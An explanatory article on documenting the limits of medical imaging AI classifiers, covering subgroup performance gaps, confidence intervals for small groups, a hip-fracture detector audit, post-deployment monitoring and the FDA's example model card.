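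Label quality varies with age. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* reports that four labelling tools, when compared with radiologists, made the most errors on patients over 80, at an average of 15.8%. But the most underdiagnosed patients in Boston were under 20, so these errors don't obviously explain that gap.

The gaps are probably real for anyone using these networks with one threshold, but nobody has shown how much of them would remain with better labels. If the gaps come from prevalence, developers can adjust thresholds or rebalance the training data, but if they come from doctors' mistakes, someone may have to relabel the images. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues are wary of separate thresholds for each group, since small groups have too few cases to set them accurately and combining age, sex and race multiplies the number of thresholds.

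A developer can check how much of a gap between groups comes from the mix of patients by resampling the test set so that the groups have similar ages and disease rates. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explored resampling for race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*.

### Corrections that work at one hospital

Yang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether a developer could remove the gaps during training and whether the gaps would return at a new hospital. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images, covering four diagnostic tasks and six training methods. Some methods gave more weight to patient groups that were rare or that the network classified poorly. Others penalised the network for retaining information about a patient's age, sex or race.

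In Boston, the network with ordinary training missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several corrected networks closed this gap with a similar AUC. But calibration tended to differ more between groups in networks with more equal underdiagnosis rates for "no finding".

The researchers then tested the networks on images from Stanford, NIH, Spain, Vietnam and another American collection. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, the networks that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. In another three, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

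One network trained at Stanford wrongly labelled ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate there. In Boston, that rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, so the network missed disease significantly more often in women.

Yang and colleagues found that, when no data from the new hospital are available, choosing the network whose internal features carried the least information about patients' demographics led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average across 42 tests, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This may not hold at a particular hospital. Only one of the outside collections recorded race, so the evidence on racial gaps is particularly thin. A statement of limits that describes a product as "tested for fairness" should name the hospitals where those tests were done.

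### The same gaps in newer models

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports, without disease labels. In principle, this training could have avoided some of the biases of human labelling. On 666 Stanford X-rays, the model diagnosed three conditions about as well as, or better than, three radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between patient groups than theirs did. In the Boston data, its underdiagnosis rate differed by about 20 percentage points between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80.

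In *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Chavoshi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested three other foundation models on 1.3 million X-rays. The largest gaps were again between age groups, reaching nearly 30 points. Research on bias in medical AI has concentrated on race and sex, but a statement of a chest X-ray model's limits would probably miss the largest gap if it left out age.

### How 95% can hide 60%

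Suppose a test set contains 400 patients with a disease, 20 of whom belong to some subgroup:

| Patients with the disease | Number | Detected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup | 20 | 12 | 60.0% |
| Everyone else | 380 | 368 | 96.8% |
| Total | 400 | 380 | 95.0% |

The overall sensitivity is the average of the two groups' sensitivities, weighted by the number of patients in each, so the subgroup has only a twentieth of the weight. A classifier could miss the disease in all 20 subgroup patients and still have an overall sensitivity of 95% by detecting it in everyone else.

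The figure of 60% is itself very uncertain. One standard formula for a 95% confidence interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of patients with the disease and z is 1.96. For 12 out of 20, the interval runs from 39% to 78%. For 380 out of 400, it runs from 92% to 97%. Even if the classifier had detected all 20 patients in the subgroup, the lower end of the interval would be 84%.

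Narrowing the interval to about 10 points either side of 60% takes roughly 92 patients with the disease. In a screening programme with as little cancer as the Swiss one described earlier, a developer would need mammograms from about 16,000 women in that subgroup. Adding healthy patients doesn't narrow the interval, and several images of the same patient narrow it less than the same number of images from different people.

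Published intervals can be too narrow. Yang, Liu and colleagues report that CheXzero's rate of missing multiple lung nodules differed by 24.1 points between men and women in Spanish data, with a 95% interval of 22.5 to 26.0. If their 102 cases were split evenly between the sexes, chance variation between patients alone would give an interval of at least 12 points on either side of the estimate. They also report a 100-point gap between age groups for breathing tubes inserted through the neck, based on 163 cases across all ages. To judge that gap, a reader would need to know how many of those cases were young adults.

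Testing many subgroups can also produce false differences. If a developer tests 20 independent subgroups and none of them really differs, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different at the usual 5% level. Developers should therefore name the main subgroups before the test and treat a difference found in any other subgroup as a hypothesis to check in a new test.

### Which subgroups to report

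Heming, Abdalla and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking bias*, want model cards for medical imaging to cover anatomy, the appearance of the disease, the scanner and the source of the images, as well as demographics. Their own examples and the studies above show why each belongs in a statement of limits:

| Characteristic | Subgroups to report | Example of a measured difference |
|---|---|---|
| Disease type and severity | Subtle and obvious cases; one finding or several | Hip-fracture sensitivity of 90.0% for subtle fractures, 98.1% overall |
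| Treatment | Already treated or not | Pneumothorax AUC of 0.94 with a drain, 0.77 without |
| Anatomy | Breast density, body size, unusual anatomy | Lower AUC in denser breasts |
| Scanner | Each make and model | Differences of 23% in sensitivity and specificity between two X-ray machines |
| Site and department | Each hospital; emergency, inpatient and intensive care | Lower sensitivity but higher specificity in emergency patients |
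| Demographics | Age, sex, race, insurance and combinations of them | Gaps of up to 30 points by age |

Patient subgroups can overlap. Heming and colleagues point out that Asian and Black women have denser breasts on average, so a classifier that performs poorly on dense tissue may appear racially biased. Adjusting its scores by race would then cause false alarms for Asian and Black women with less dense breasts, and would not help white women with dense breasts. Reporting density and race together would help a developer avoid this mistake.

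Broad categories can also hide differences. RSNA's *Addressing AI and Health Inequities in Radiology* describes a study that used more detailed ethnic labels, because "Asian" can cover Indian, Korean and Chinese patients.

*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* stresses that subgroups can be checked only if someone keeps the information that identifies them. If the developer had no record of which patients had chest drains, for example, the statement should list patients with chest drains as a subgroup nobody could check.

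### Writing "not enough data to tell"

A developer with few cases may be tempted to write "no significant difference was found". Readers will tend to take this as good news, although a test on 20 patients can easily miss a serious difference. It is better to give the counts and the interval, and then state what they do and do not settle. For a classifier with 95% sensitivity overall, the entries might look like this:

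| Result in the subgroup | What to write |
|---|---|
| 12 of 20 cases detected | "Sensitivity is lower in this group. The classifier detected 12 of 20 cases (60%; 95% interval 39% to 78%). The size of the drop is uncertain." |
| 18 of 20 cases detected | "Not enough data to tell whether sensitivity is lower in this group. The classifier detected 18 of 20 cases (90%; 95% interval 70% to 97%)." |
| No cases in the test data | "Not tested in this group. Sensitivity is unknown." |

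The first two rows each have 20 cases. Detecting 12 of them is enough to establish a problem, because the whole interval lies far below 95%. A result of 18 detected is consistent with a classifier that works as well in this group as in any other, but also with one that misses three cases in ten.

Each entry should also tell the clinician what to do, such as not to rely on a negative result when reading these patients' images. A row is worth printing even when it is empty, for example because nobody has tested the product on children. *State-of-the-art review* (Dai, Zhong and Xiao, 2026) reports that only four of 213 radiology AI devices approved in Europe were clearly labelled for use in children.

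## A hip-fracture detector audited before use, and monitoring after installation

A developer can write a useful statement of limits only after somebody has searched for failures. In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) searched for failures in a network that detects hip fractures (breaks at the top of the thigh bone). They did this before any trial on patients and published the failures alongside the usual accuracy figures.

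Some hip fractures are hard to see on the first X-ray, so up to 10% of patients with a suspected fracture need further scans. Only about a third of those scanned turn out to have a fracture. The researchers hoped the network would settle more cases from the first X-ray, so that patients could have surgery sooner.

### The comparison with radiologists

The researchers trained the network on 45,786 X-rays of single hips from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They tested it on 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from other emergency patients there. The reference standard combined X-ray reports, later scans and surgical records, with at least six months of follow-up. Five radiologists read the same 400 images on high-quality monitors, knowing only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray.

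The network's AUC was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for the radiologists as a group. At its operating threshold of 0.62, it detected 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. No doctor in the study had a higher sensitivity or specificity.

Part of this lead came from the scoring. The radiologists could answer "definitely fracture", "no fracture" or one of two uncertain answers with a request for further imaging. Only "definitely fracture" counted as a positive, so a radiologist who called a real fracture "likely" got no credit for it. The researchers chose this rule to find out whether the network could spare patients further scans. When they also counted "likely fracture" as a positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985, with a 95% interval of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the network's result. Reports that the network outperformed radiologists should therefore include the scoring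 rule.

### A threshold that failed at Stanford

For external validation, the researchers tested the network on 40 fractured and 41 unfractured hips from Stanford University Medical Center. The AUC was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide figure. At the threshold of 0.62, however, the network detected only 30 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity had fallen from 95.5% to 75.0%, and the researchers judged that this would make it unusable at Stanford. The 95% confidence interval for 30 out of 40 is 60% to 86%, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

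To bring sensitivity back above 95%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which gave a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 87.8%. Both figures are probably somewhat too high, because they chose the threshold on the same 81 images they used to measure its performance.

Some Stanford fractures must have scored far below 0.62 but still above most of the healthy hips, so the AUC hardly changed. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, Oakden-Rayner (2021) writes that the team had no reasonable explanation. Oakden-Rayner assumes that a model with a stable AUC should also have fairly stable sensitivity and specificity at a given threshold, but that isn't true in general, because the AUC depends only on how the scores rank patients. It's still unclear why the scores fell at Stanford. Different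 scanners are an obvious possible cause, but the Adelaide data did not record the scanner models.

### Errors in abnormal bones

A radiologist on the team reviewed all ten errors from the Adelaide test and noticed several hips with abnormal bones or joints. The team then went back through the 400 images and found six such hips, with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the internal pattern of the bone, or a severely deformed head of the thigh bone. The network was wrong about three of the six, which accounted for its only false alarm and two of its nine missed fractures. Its error rate was 50% in this group and 2.5% overall.

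With only six cases, the 95% interval for that 50% runs from 19% to 81%. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the radiologist defined the group after seeing the errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings are statistically weak and present them as leads. A developer should test many more hips with these conditions before deciding how large the problem is.

Another missed fracture was more surprising, because the broken bone was so far out of place that a person would easily have seen it. Heatmaps suggested that the network used Shenton's line, a smooth curve along the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and the pelvis. In this X-ray, the broken pieces happened to form a similar curve, which might explain the error, but one image can't confirm it.

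The study's subgroup results would not have revealed this failure because they were AUCs, and the network's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. The missed fracture presumably scored above the healthy hips but below the 0.62 threshold. The researchers concluded that the subgroups showed no obviously abnormal behaviour, but sensitivity at that threshold in each subgroup would have been a stricter test. The 2020 study of hidden subtypes had already found sensitivity differences that AUCs did not show in a hip-fracture network.

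### The audit, step by step

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the full procedure and uses the hip detector as its main example. Liu and colleagues adapted the procedure from a framework that Raji and colleagues wrote for AI in general.

The auditors first set the scope by writing down the detector's intended use and the benefits the hospital expects. The detector is meant to find hip fractures so that the orthopaedic team can admit the patient and order more scans if necessary. The benefits include faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcomes so serious that they should never happen.

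They then map the clinical pathway before and after the software, including how staff take and prepare the image, who receives the result, what that person does next and which existing checks might catch a mistake. In emergency departments, doctors often start treatment before a radiologist has written a formal report, so a wrong result from the hip detector could affect a patient before the radiologist checks it.

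The auditors use this map to list the ways each step could fail, a method borrowed from engineering called failure modes and effects analysis. The hip audit scored every failure from 1 to 4 for both severity and occurrence. For severity, 1 means no injury and 4 means possible injury or death and an extreme loss of trust. For occurrence, 1 means at most once in six months and 4 means several times a day.

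Such analyses often include a third score for how likely staff are to notice the failure in time. The hip audit left it out because most failures would have been hard to detect in the existing workflow and would have received similar scores. This is worrying, since it implies that the doctors could not be relied on to catch the network's mistakes.

The scores combine into a risk priority number, which Liu and colleagues use only to decide which failures to deal with first. They warn against treating it as a measure of safety or setting a cut-off below which a risk is acceptable. The scores are subjective, so two teams could rank the same failures differently.

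Here is one row of a failure table for the hip detector, set out vertically. The scores are illustrative and do not come from the published audit.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step in the pathway | The network reads an emergency X-ray before the radiologist reports it |
| Failure mode | It gives the wrong answer for a hip with Paget's disease or a severely deformed femoral head |
| Possible cause | Too few such hips in the training data (not confirmed) |
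| Effect on the patient | A missed fracture delays surgery; a false alarm leads to a needless admission or scan |
| Evidence | Wrong in 3 of 6 cases: two missed fractures and one false alarm |
| Severity | 4, because a missed hip fracture can lead to serious injury or death |
| Occurrence | 2, because these conditions are uncommon (6 of the 400 test images) |
| Risk priority number | 4 × 2 = 8, out of a maximum of 16 |
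| Existing check | The radiologist's report, which may arrive after treatment decisions |
| Action | Test more of these hips; until then, a radiologist reads them before anyone acts on the result |

The auditors start with error analysis, checking every false alarm and missed case for common features and comparing them with cases the software got right. They then run subgroup tests on patient characteristics, disease types that experts consider risky, and any new group suggested by the error analysis. Labelling a new group takes expert time, so the auditors can use the ranking to start with the most serious risks.

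The auditors can also stress-test the detector by altering images to see whether its answer changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers on COVID-19 X-rays. The hip-fracture paper describes no such test. Adjusting the contrast and sharpness of the Adelaide X-rays to resemble Stanford's might have shown whether image processing caused the drop in scores.

The last step is to decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital usually can't change the model, but it can add human checks, keep some patients' images away from it or stop using it. For the hip detector, Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring its performance on deformed hips and excluding those hips from its use if further evidence confirms the problem.

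Exclusion only works if somebody can identify these patients before the software runs. A radiographer may notice a badly deformed hip, but might not know a patient has Paget's disease until a doctor reads the X-ray. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusions could leave some groups with worse care than everyone else.

The hip audit was not independent, because Oakden-Rayner, who defined the fracture subgroups and carried out the audit, had also helped develop the network. Liu and colleagues leave open who should do audits in general. They point out that a hospital can do most of the work without access to the model's code, as long as the manufacturer lets the hospital run its own images through the model and see the results.

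### Turning the findings into written limits

For the hip detector, the entries could look like this:

| Audit finding | Entry in the statement of limits |
|---|---|
| Threshold failed at a new site | "At a threshold of 0.62, sensitivity was 95.5% in Adelaide (191 of 200) and 75.0% at Stanford (30 of 40). Do not use the detector at a new hospital until its threshold has been checked on local X-rays." |
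| Errors in abnormal bones | "Wrong in 3 of 6 hips with Paget's disease or severe deformity of the femoral head. Do not rely on a positive or negative result in these patients." |
| Obvious fracture missed | "The detector missed one clearly displaced fracture. The cause is unknown. A negative result does not rule out a fracture, even an obvious one." |
| Few subtle fractures | "Not enough data to tell how well the detector finds subtle fractures (9 in the test set)." |
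| Metal implants excluded | "Not tested on hips with metal implants. The software rejects these X-rays, and a clinician must read them." |
| Missing records | "Performance by race, ethnicity and scanner model is unknown, because the Adelaide data did not record them." |

The missing scanner models matter more than a line at the bottom of a table may suggest. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues had already reported in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019) that a hip-fracture model could draw on information about the patient and the hospital's procedures. Without scanner records, nobody could check whether the Adelaide network relied on differences between scanners.

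The entry on metal implants also applies to many patients. The researchers removed 18,981 of the 69,344 hip X-rays in the Adelaide collection, more than a quarter, because they showed implants.

### Testing the software on local images

A hospital that buys a classifier has to find out whether the manufacturer's figures hold for its own scanners and patients, which is called local acceptance testing. The American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cover it in a preview version of their *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which has no adoption date and should be read as a draft. The draft calls for local experts to test the software on local data, using performance targets agreed beforehand and suited to the hospital's patient groups. Agreeing the targets first makes it harder to excuse a poor result from a product the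 hospital has already paid for.

In the Stanford test, 40 fractures were enough to reveal a fall of 20 percentage points. At Adelaide's prevalence of 14%, a hospital would need about 290 consecutive hip X-rays to collect 40 fractures. But that would be too few to confirm a smaller drop. If the detector found 36 of the 40, the 95% confidence interval would run from 77% to 96%, which still includes the Adelaide figure. A hospital that chooses a new threshold should also test it on a second set of images, which the Stanford study did not do.

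*Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance for British hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a trial period in "shadow mode". The software processes real patients' images, but clinicians don't see the results. Staff compare its answers with the radiologists' reports, and experts review the disagreements. The hospital can then calculate how many extra cases the software would have found:

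Enhanced detection rate = cases missed in the report but correctly flagged by the software ÷ all confirmed cases

For example, if a hospital confirmed 50 collapsed lungs and the software had correctly flagged three that the reports missed, the rate would be 6%. This rate measures potential benefit, because the radiologists might have ignored the flags. It also leaves out the time they would have spent on false ones.

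The comparison also can't detect errors that the software and the report share. When both miss a collapsed lung, the case counts as a true negative, which makes the software's sensitivity look better than it is. To estimate how often this happens, a hospital could have an expert re-read a random sample of the cases where both found nothing, or check whether those patients later came back with the disease.

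### Monitoring and disagreements

The Royal College of Radiologists starts with an inventory of the software in use, which UK regulations have required since October 2024 for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The inventory must list the company, product, current version, and the years in which the hospital first installed the product and began using that version. This record is limited because two updates in one year would be hard to tell apart, and it does not include the threshold, which was the problem at Stanford.

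The guidance then divides monitoring into people, process and product. Staff should check whether clinicians are using the software as intended, whether it is processing every relevant image on time, and whether its results are accurate. Accuracy is the hardest to check, because the correct diagnosis may only become clear after an operation or a later scan.

A hospital can monitor some warning signs without knowing the correct diagnoses, such as the share of images the software flags. In an emergency department where 14% of hips have fractures, the hip detector would flag about 14% of hips with the sensitivity and specificity measured in Adelaide, but 10.5% with the Stanford figures. Staff could notice that fall within a few months, although a real drop in the number of fractures would look the same.

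Another sign is how often the software and the radiologist disagree. In the guidance's example, disagreements over collapsed lungs rise from 3% in one audit to 8% in the next. The hospital reviews those cases and monitors all the software's collapsed-lung findings more closely until it knows the cause. The number of cases matters here too. If each audit covered 100 X-rays, disagreements would rise from three to eight, which could easily be chance. With 500 X-rays in each, they would rise from 15 to 40, which is very unlikely to be chance.

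The disagreement rate doesn't show who was right, so the log should record the final diagnosis as well as the two answers, the software version and the threshold. The rate also becomes harder to interpret once radiologists can see the software's results. If they begin to accept its answers without enough checking, disagreements will fall and the software will seem to have improved. The American College of Radiology's draft suggests tracking how often clinicians override the software, to find users who need training and models that perform badly. But a clinician who never overrides it may be using very good software or may have stopped checking.

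### Incidents and suspension

The Royal College of Radiologists tells staff to report harm and near misses through the hospital's own incident system and to the UK's medicines and devices regulator, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. Near misses are worth reporting because, as Liu and colleagues point out, another hospital may lack the check that prevented the harm.

The guidance describes a hypothetical case of a child with a brain bleed. The hospital's triage software was not meant for children, so it did not move the scan up the queue. The radiographer saw the abnormality but told nobody, assuming that the software would flag it. The radiologist reached the scan several hours later. Afterwards, the department kept the software for adults and changed its system to put every child's head CT at the top of the list, so that prioritising these scans does not depend on anyone remembering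 the software's limits.

A hospital should decide in advance what would make it suspend a product. Liu and colleagues recommend a "hard stop", a minimum level of performance below which staff withdraw the software immediately. The Royal College of Radiologists allows a more gradual response, in which a rise in disagreements or a fall in sensitivity may lead to closer monitoring, extra sampling or temporary suspension. Each hospital sets its own thresholds for these steps, and the guidance gives no figure for suspension.

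A hospital can't justify a hard stop until it has enough evidence that the detector's performance has fallen. Suppose a hospital X-rays 30 fractured hips a month. At Adelaide's sensitivity, the detector would miss one or two of them, and at Stanford's it would miss seven or eight. A review of confirmed fractures could reveal a change that large within a month or two. A fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% would take much longer to establish, and for a rare disease a hospital might never see enough cases. Gradual responses make more sense for these smaller changes, especially since sudden withdrawal can cause harm if a department depends on the software.

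### How updates make a statement out of date

A statement of limits describes one version of a classifier, tested on images from particular machines. The same statement can be accurate when the hospital buys the product and wrong a year later if the classifier has been updated or the machines replaced.

The classifier itself may change. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small growths that doctors follow over time to see whether they enlarge. An audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The audit does not show which version was more accurate, but a doctor comparing measurements from before and after the update could have mistaken a difference between the versions for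 nodule growth.

The images may also change while the classifier stays the same, as happened with the mammography upgrade that made a classifier recall far more cases. AI-based image reconstruction is a newer source of such changes. Software turns the signals collected by CT and MRI scanners into images. AI can use patterns learned from other people's scans to produce a clean-looking image from fewer signals, which allows faster scans or lower doses of radiation. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) stress that AI reconstruction can't add information about the patient that the scanner never collected. They work at the FDA, but the paper gives their own views.

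They demonstrate the danger with a brain scan to which they added an artificial lesion. The lesion was visible with both conventional and AI reconstruction at four times the normal scanning speed, but disappeared from both at eight times. A radiologist would probably have distrusted the conventional image at the higher speed because it was so poor, but the AI image looked good enough for a diagnosis. By a standard measure of error, that AI image was better than the conventional image at four times the normal speed, which still showed the lesion.

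Delfino and colleagues also cite a study of cancer that had spread to the liver. Radiologists rated AI-reconstructed CT scans slightly higher for quality than conventional ones (3.6 against 3.4 out of 5), but found only 136 of 161 tumours on them, compared with 159 on the conventional scans. The AI scans also used less radiation, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the lower dose. AI reconstruction can also produce false findings, such as the appearance of cartilage damage in a 30-year-old man's hip MRI.

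These examples concern images and human readers, and Delfino and colleagues do not report how classifiers perform on such images. But no classifier can detect a lesion that the reconstruction has removed from the image, and one trained on conventional images may perform worse on images with a different texture. A sensitivity measured before a hospital switched to AI reconstruction is therefore not good evidence of how the classifier will perform afterwards.

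The scanner's own documents may not help. According to Delfino and colleagues, many imaging products reach the US market for very general purposes, based on laboratory tests and overall image quality. Their makers generally don't have to show how well doctors can find a particular disease on the images. The American College of Radiology's draft doesn't help either, because it excludes AI that runs only on the scanner. Under the draft, a hospital could have a complete inventory of its classifiers but no record that their input images had changed.

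A statement of limits should therefore name the classifier version, the scanners, and the image-processing and reconstruction software used in each test. The hospital can compare this list with its own equipment and repeat the relevant tests after a change. If the classifier changes, staff can run archived images through the old and new versions. Archived images are of little use after a scanner change because they were made with the old software, so the hospital has to collect new ones, and it may take weeks or months to see enough patients with the disease.

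## The FDA's example model card, and what US device summaries disclose

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019 for machine learning in general. According to Heming and colleagues, the original card already included separate results for different groups of people. It also covered equipment, because face detection can work better with some cameras than with others.

Researchers then developed a medical version, the Model Facts label, to help clinicians decide when to use a model's output and when not to. Heming and colleagues searched publications from 2018 to 2024 and found that these labels usually gave only overall performance, an average that can hide a model's failure on untreated collapsed lungs.

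Heming and colleagues' own example cards, for a chest X-ray model and a mammography model, add results by anatomy, appearance of the disease, equipment and hospital department. The researchers also wanted results by language and socioeconomic status, but didn't have the data. The mammography model did worse on architectural distortion, in which breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. The chest X-ray model did worse when a patient had only one abnormality.

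The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2024) drafted a model card that covers the model, the technical infrastructure and the staff who work with it. Its working group included people from hospitals, Amazon, Microsoft and the imaging company Aidoc. Developers label each test as internal, external, local or prospective, so a buyer can see whether a sensitivity of, say, 95% was measured at the developer's own hospital or at a new site.

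CHAI also recommends a new card whenever the intended use changes, someone discovers a new risk, the main results shift significantly or the developer rebuilds the model. Hospitals should ask for an updated card every year regardless. Most of these triggers depend on the developer, so a hospital that replaces its scanners would have to work out for itself whether the card applies.

The draft's weak point is its entry for limitations. The instructions ask developers for all known risks and inappropriate uses, but not for how much worse the model performs in each situation, so a developer could fill in the entry with "performance may vary".

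### The FDA's draft guidance

The US regulator's version appeared in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit when they want to sell an AI device. These are the labelling recommendations that bear most directly on a classifier's limits:

| Part of the labelling | What the FDA recommends including |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Compatible machines and acceptable scanning protocols; what happens if an input is missing |
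| Output and automation | What the output means, how to use it, and how much the device does without a person |
| Development data | Sources, study sites, sample size, demographics and reference standard |
| Test data | Sources, study sites, sample size, study design, reference standard and success criteria set in advance |
| Performance | Results with confidence intervals, broken down by patient group, site and equipment, and for each operating point |
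| Adjustable settings | When to choose a different operating point, and how users can tell which one is active |
| Monitoring | Tools and instructions, if safe use depends on the user checking performance |
| Limitations | A description of "all known limitations" |

The recommendations on operating points would help with a failure like the hip-fracture detector's at Stanford, where the AUC remained good but the threshold no longer worked. A hospital would see the sensitivity and specificity at every available threshold, both overall and by subgroup.

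The FDA wants labelling to include limitations even when they are too mild to count as a contraindication, warning or precaution. In its example, the training set included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease. A doctor would benefit from knowing this when the model suggests that form as the diagnosis.

The word "known" leaves a gap, because a manufacturer that has never tried its product on a certain scanner doesn't know of any limitation there. An example model card in the guidance's appendix partly closes this gap. Its section on performance and limitations has entries for:

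- accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals
- known biases or failure modes
- reproducibility of the output
- patient groups with little data in training or testing
- weaknesses in how the developer built or evaluated the model
- known circumstances in which the input will differ from the development and test data

The FDA does not require a model card, and it says manufacturers should not treat its example as a template.

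The guidance has also been slow to progress. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the final version on its second-tier list of documents to publish if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027. The guidance was still a draft when that fiscal year began in October 2026.

### A worked example with an invented heart test

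The FDA's example model card describes a fictional device that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. An ECG isn't an image, but the documentation problems are the same. The device screens adults for "Disease X", defined as a left ventricle wall at least 15 mm thick. The reference standard is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, done within 30 days of the ECG.

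The invented study covers 25,000 patients from five US health systems, of whom 5,000 have the disease. The model flags 4,200 of them, along with 3,400 of the 20,000 healthy patients. This gives a sensitivity of 84%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55%.

The FDA then explains the results in plain language, which is a good idea. Among 1,000 patients, the device would correctly flag 168 and wrongly flag 136, or 0.8 false alarms for every case it finds. But these numbers assume that 20% of patients have the disease. With the same sensitivity and specificity, they change quickly as the disease becomes rarer:

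| Prevalence | Cases found per 1,000 patients | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 168 | 32 | 136 | 55% |
| 10% | 84 | 16 | 153 | 35% |
| 5% | 42 | 8 | 162 | 21% |
| 2% | 17 | 3 | 167 | 9% |

The FDA's example model card gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55% but not the prevalence in the test patients. At 2% prevalence, a doctor would see about ten false alarms for each real case. Readers can use the card's sensitivity and specificity to recalculate PPV for another clinic, but the card doesn't state that they need to.

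The difference could easily matter for this device. Everyone in the invented study had an echocardiogram soon after the ECG, and doctors usually order one because they suspect a heart problem. The card promotes the device for screening in places where heart imaging may not be available. Patients there could be much healthier on average than those in the study. Those with disease might also have milder cases, which could lower sensitivity too.

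The invented study had to show, with 95% confidence, a PPV of at least 50%. Whether a device meets this target depends heavily on how common the disease is among the study's participants. At this sensitivity and specificity, PPV falls below 50% when prevalence is below about 17%. With the same sensitivity, the device would need a specificity of about 98.3% to reach a PPV of 50% at 2% prevalence. A manufacturer could avoid misleading anyone by printing PPV at several plausible prevalences, as in the table above.

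Another figure in the plain-language explanation is easy to misread. The FDA says that finding one extra true case means assessing about two patients, based on this formula:

Number needed to predict = 1 ÷ (PPV + NPV − 1) = 1.97

NPV, the negative predictive value, is 95% in this example. A clinic would have to test about six people to find one case (1,000 ÷ 168), or about 60 at 2% prevalence. A clinic planning its workload would probably misread "two patients" as two ECGs.

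### Missing limitations in the completed card

The invented study in the FDA's example model card excluded patients with pacemakers. The indications for use, which define the patients the device is for, cover people over 22 with an ECG from one of four compatible machines and don't mention pacemakers. The exclusion appears only in the study description, with no advice about what to do for these patients.

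A pacemaker's electrical pulses change the ECG, so there is good reason to doubt the example device's result for patients with pacemakers. The device displays an error message if a recording fails its quality checks or doesn't meet its input requirements, but it is unclear from the FDA's example whether an ECG from someone with a pacemaker would be rejected. If it were accepted, a doctor could receive the result "Disease X not likely" even though the study included no one with a pacemaker. A better card would list pacemakers as an untested condition and include an instruction to arrange an echocardiogram instead.

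The researchers in the example also excluded recordings that had missing or corrupt data or weren't exactly ten seconds long. The card doesn't include the number of recordings excluded, so a clinic can't estimate how often the device would fail to give an answer.

The blank card has an entry for known biases or failure modes, but the completed one omits it. The "Performance and Limitations" section contains results and study exclusions but describes nothing as a limitation. Under risk management, the card lists model bias and use on unsupported patients or equipment as possible causes of false results, which is true of practically any classifier.

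A more specific limitation on the card is that the model's performance may not be "fully characterized" in patients under 40, because they made up only 10% of the sample. But 10% of 25,000 patients is 2,500 people. If a fifth of them had the disease, the study would have about 500 cases in this age group, enough to estimate sensitivity to within about three percentage points. The FDA gives the sensitivity for this group, 84.9%, elsewhere in the same document.

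The example's smallest racial group is a much better candidate for a warning. Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the study, or 75 people, perhaps 15 of whom have the disease. If the model detected 13 of those 15, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 62% to 96%. The FDA lists a sensitivity of 83.6% for this group, with placeholders for the interval. It explains that it couldn't calculate intervals for fictitious data and tells manufacturers to include them.

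All the results by race, age, ECG machine and hospital are outside the card, in the longer public summary that contains it. The FDA allows this because manufacturers don't have to repeat information, but a hospital that saves only the card won't have any of these subgroup results.

The summary also compares the fictional device with an older one already on sale. It gives the new device's sensitivity as 87%, measured on patients from the two hospital networks that supplied the training data, although the larger five-site study found 84%. The older device's sensitivity is 82% (interval 78% to 85%), so using the 87% figure makes the improvement look bigger than it probably is.

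The five-site study may not have been fully external. The example labels the two training networks Hospital A and Hospital B, and the five test sites A to E. If A and B are the same hospitals in both sets, about two fifths of the test patients came from sites that also supplied training data. The FDA describes the training and test datasets as independent, but that could mean different patients or different hospitals, and a real card should specify which.

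Some parts of the example are worth copying. Before using the device more widely, each hospital either tries it for a month on a subset of its patients or supplies past data for a test. All hospitals can see anonymised reports of the device's successes and failures elsewhere. Software recalculates the device's performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result falls outside the expected range.

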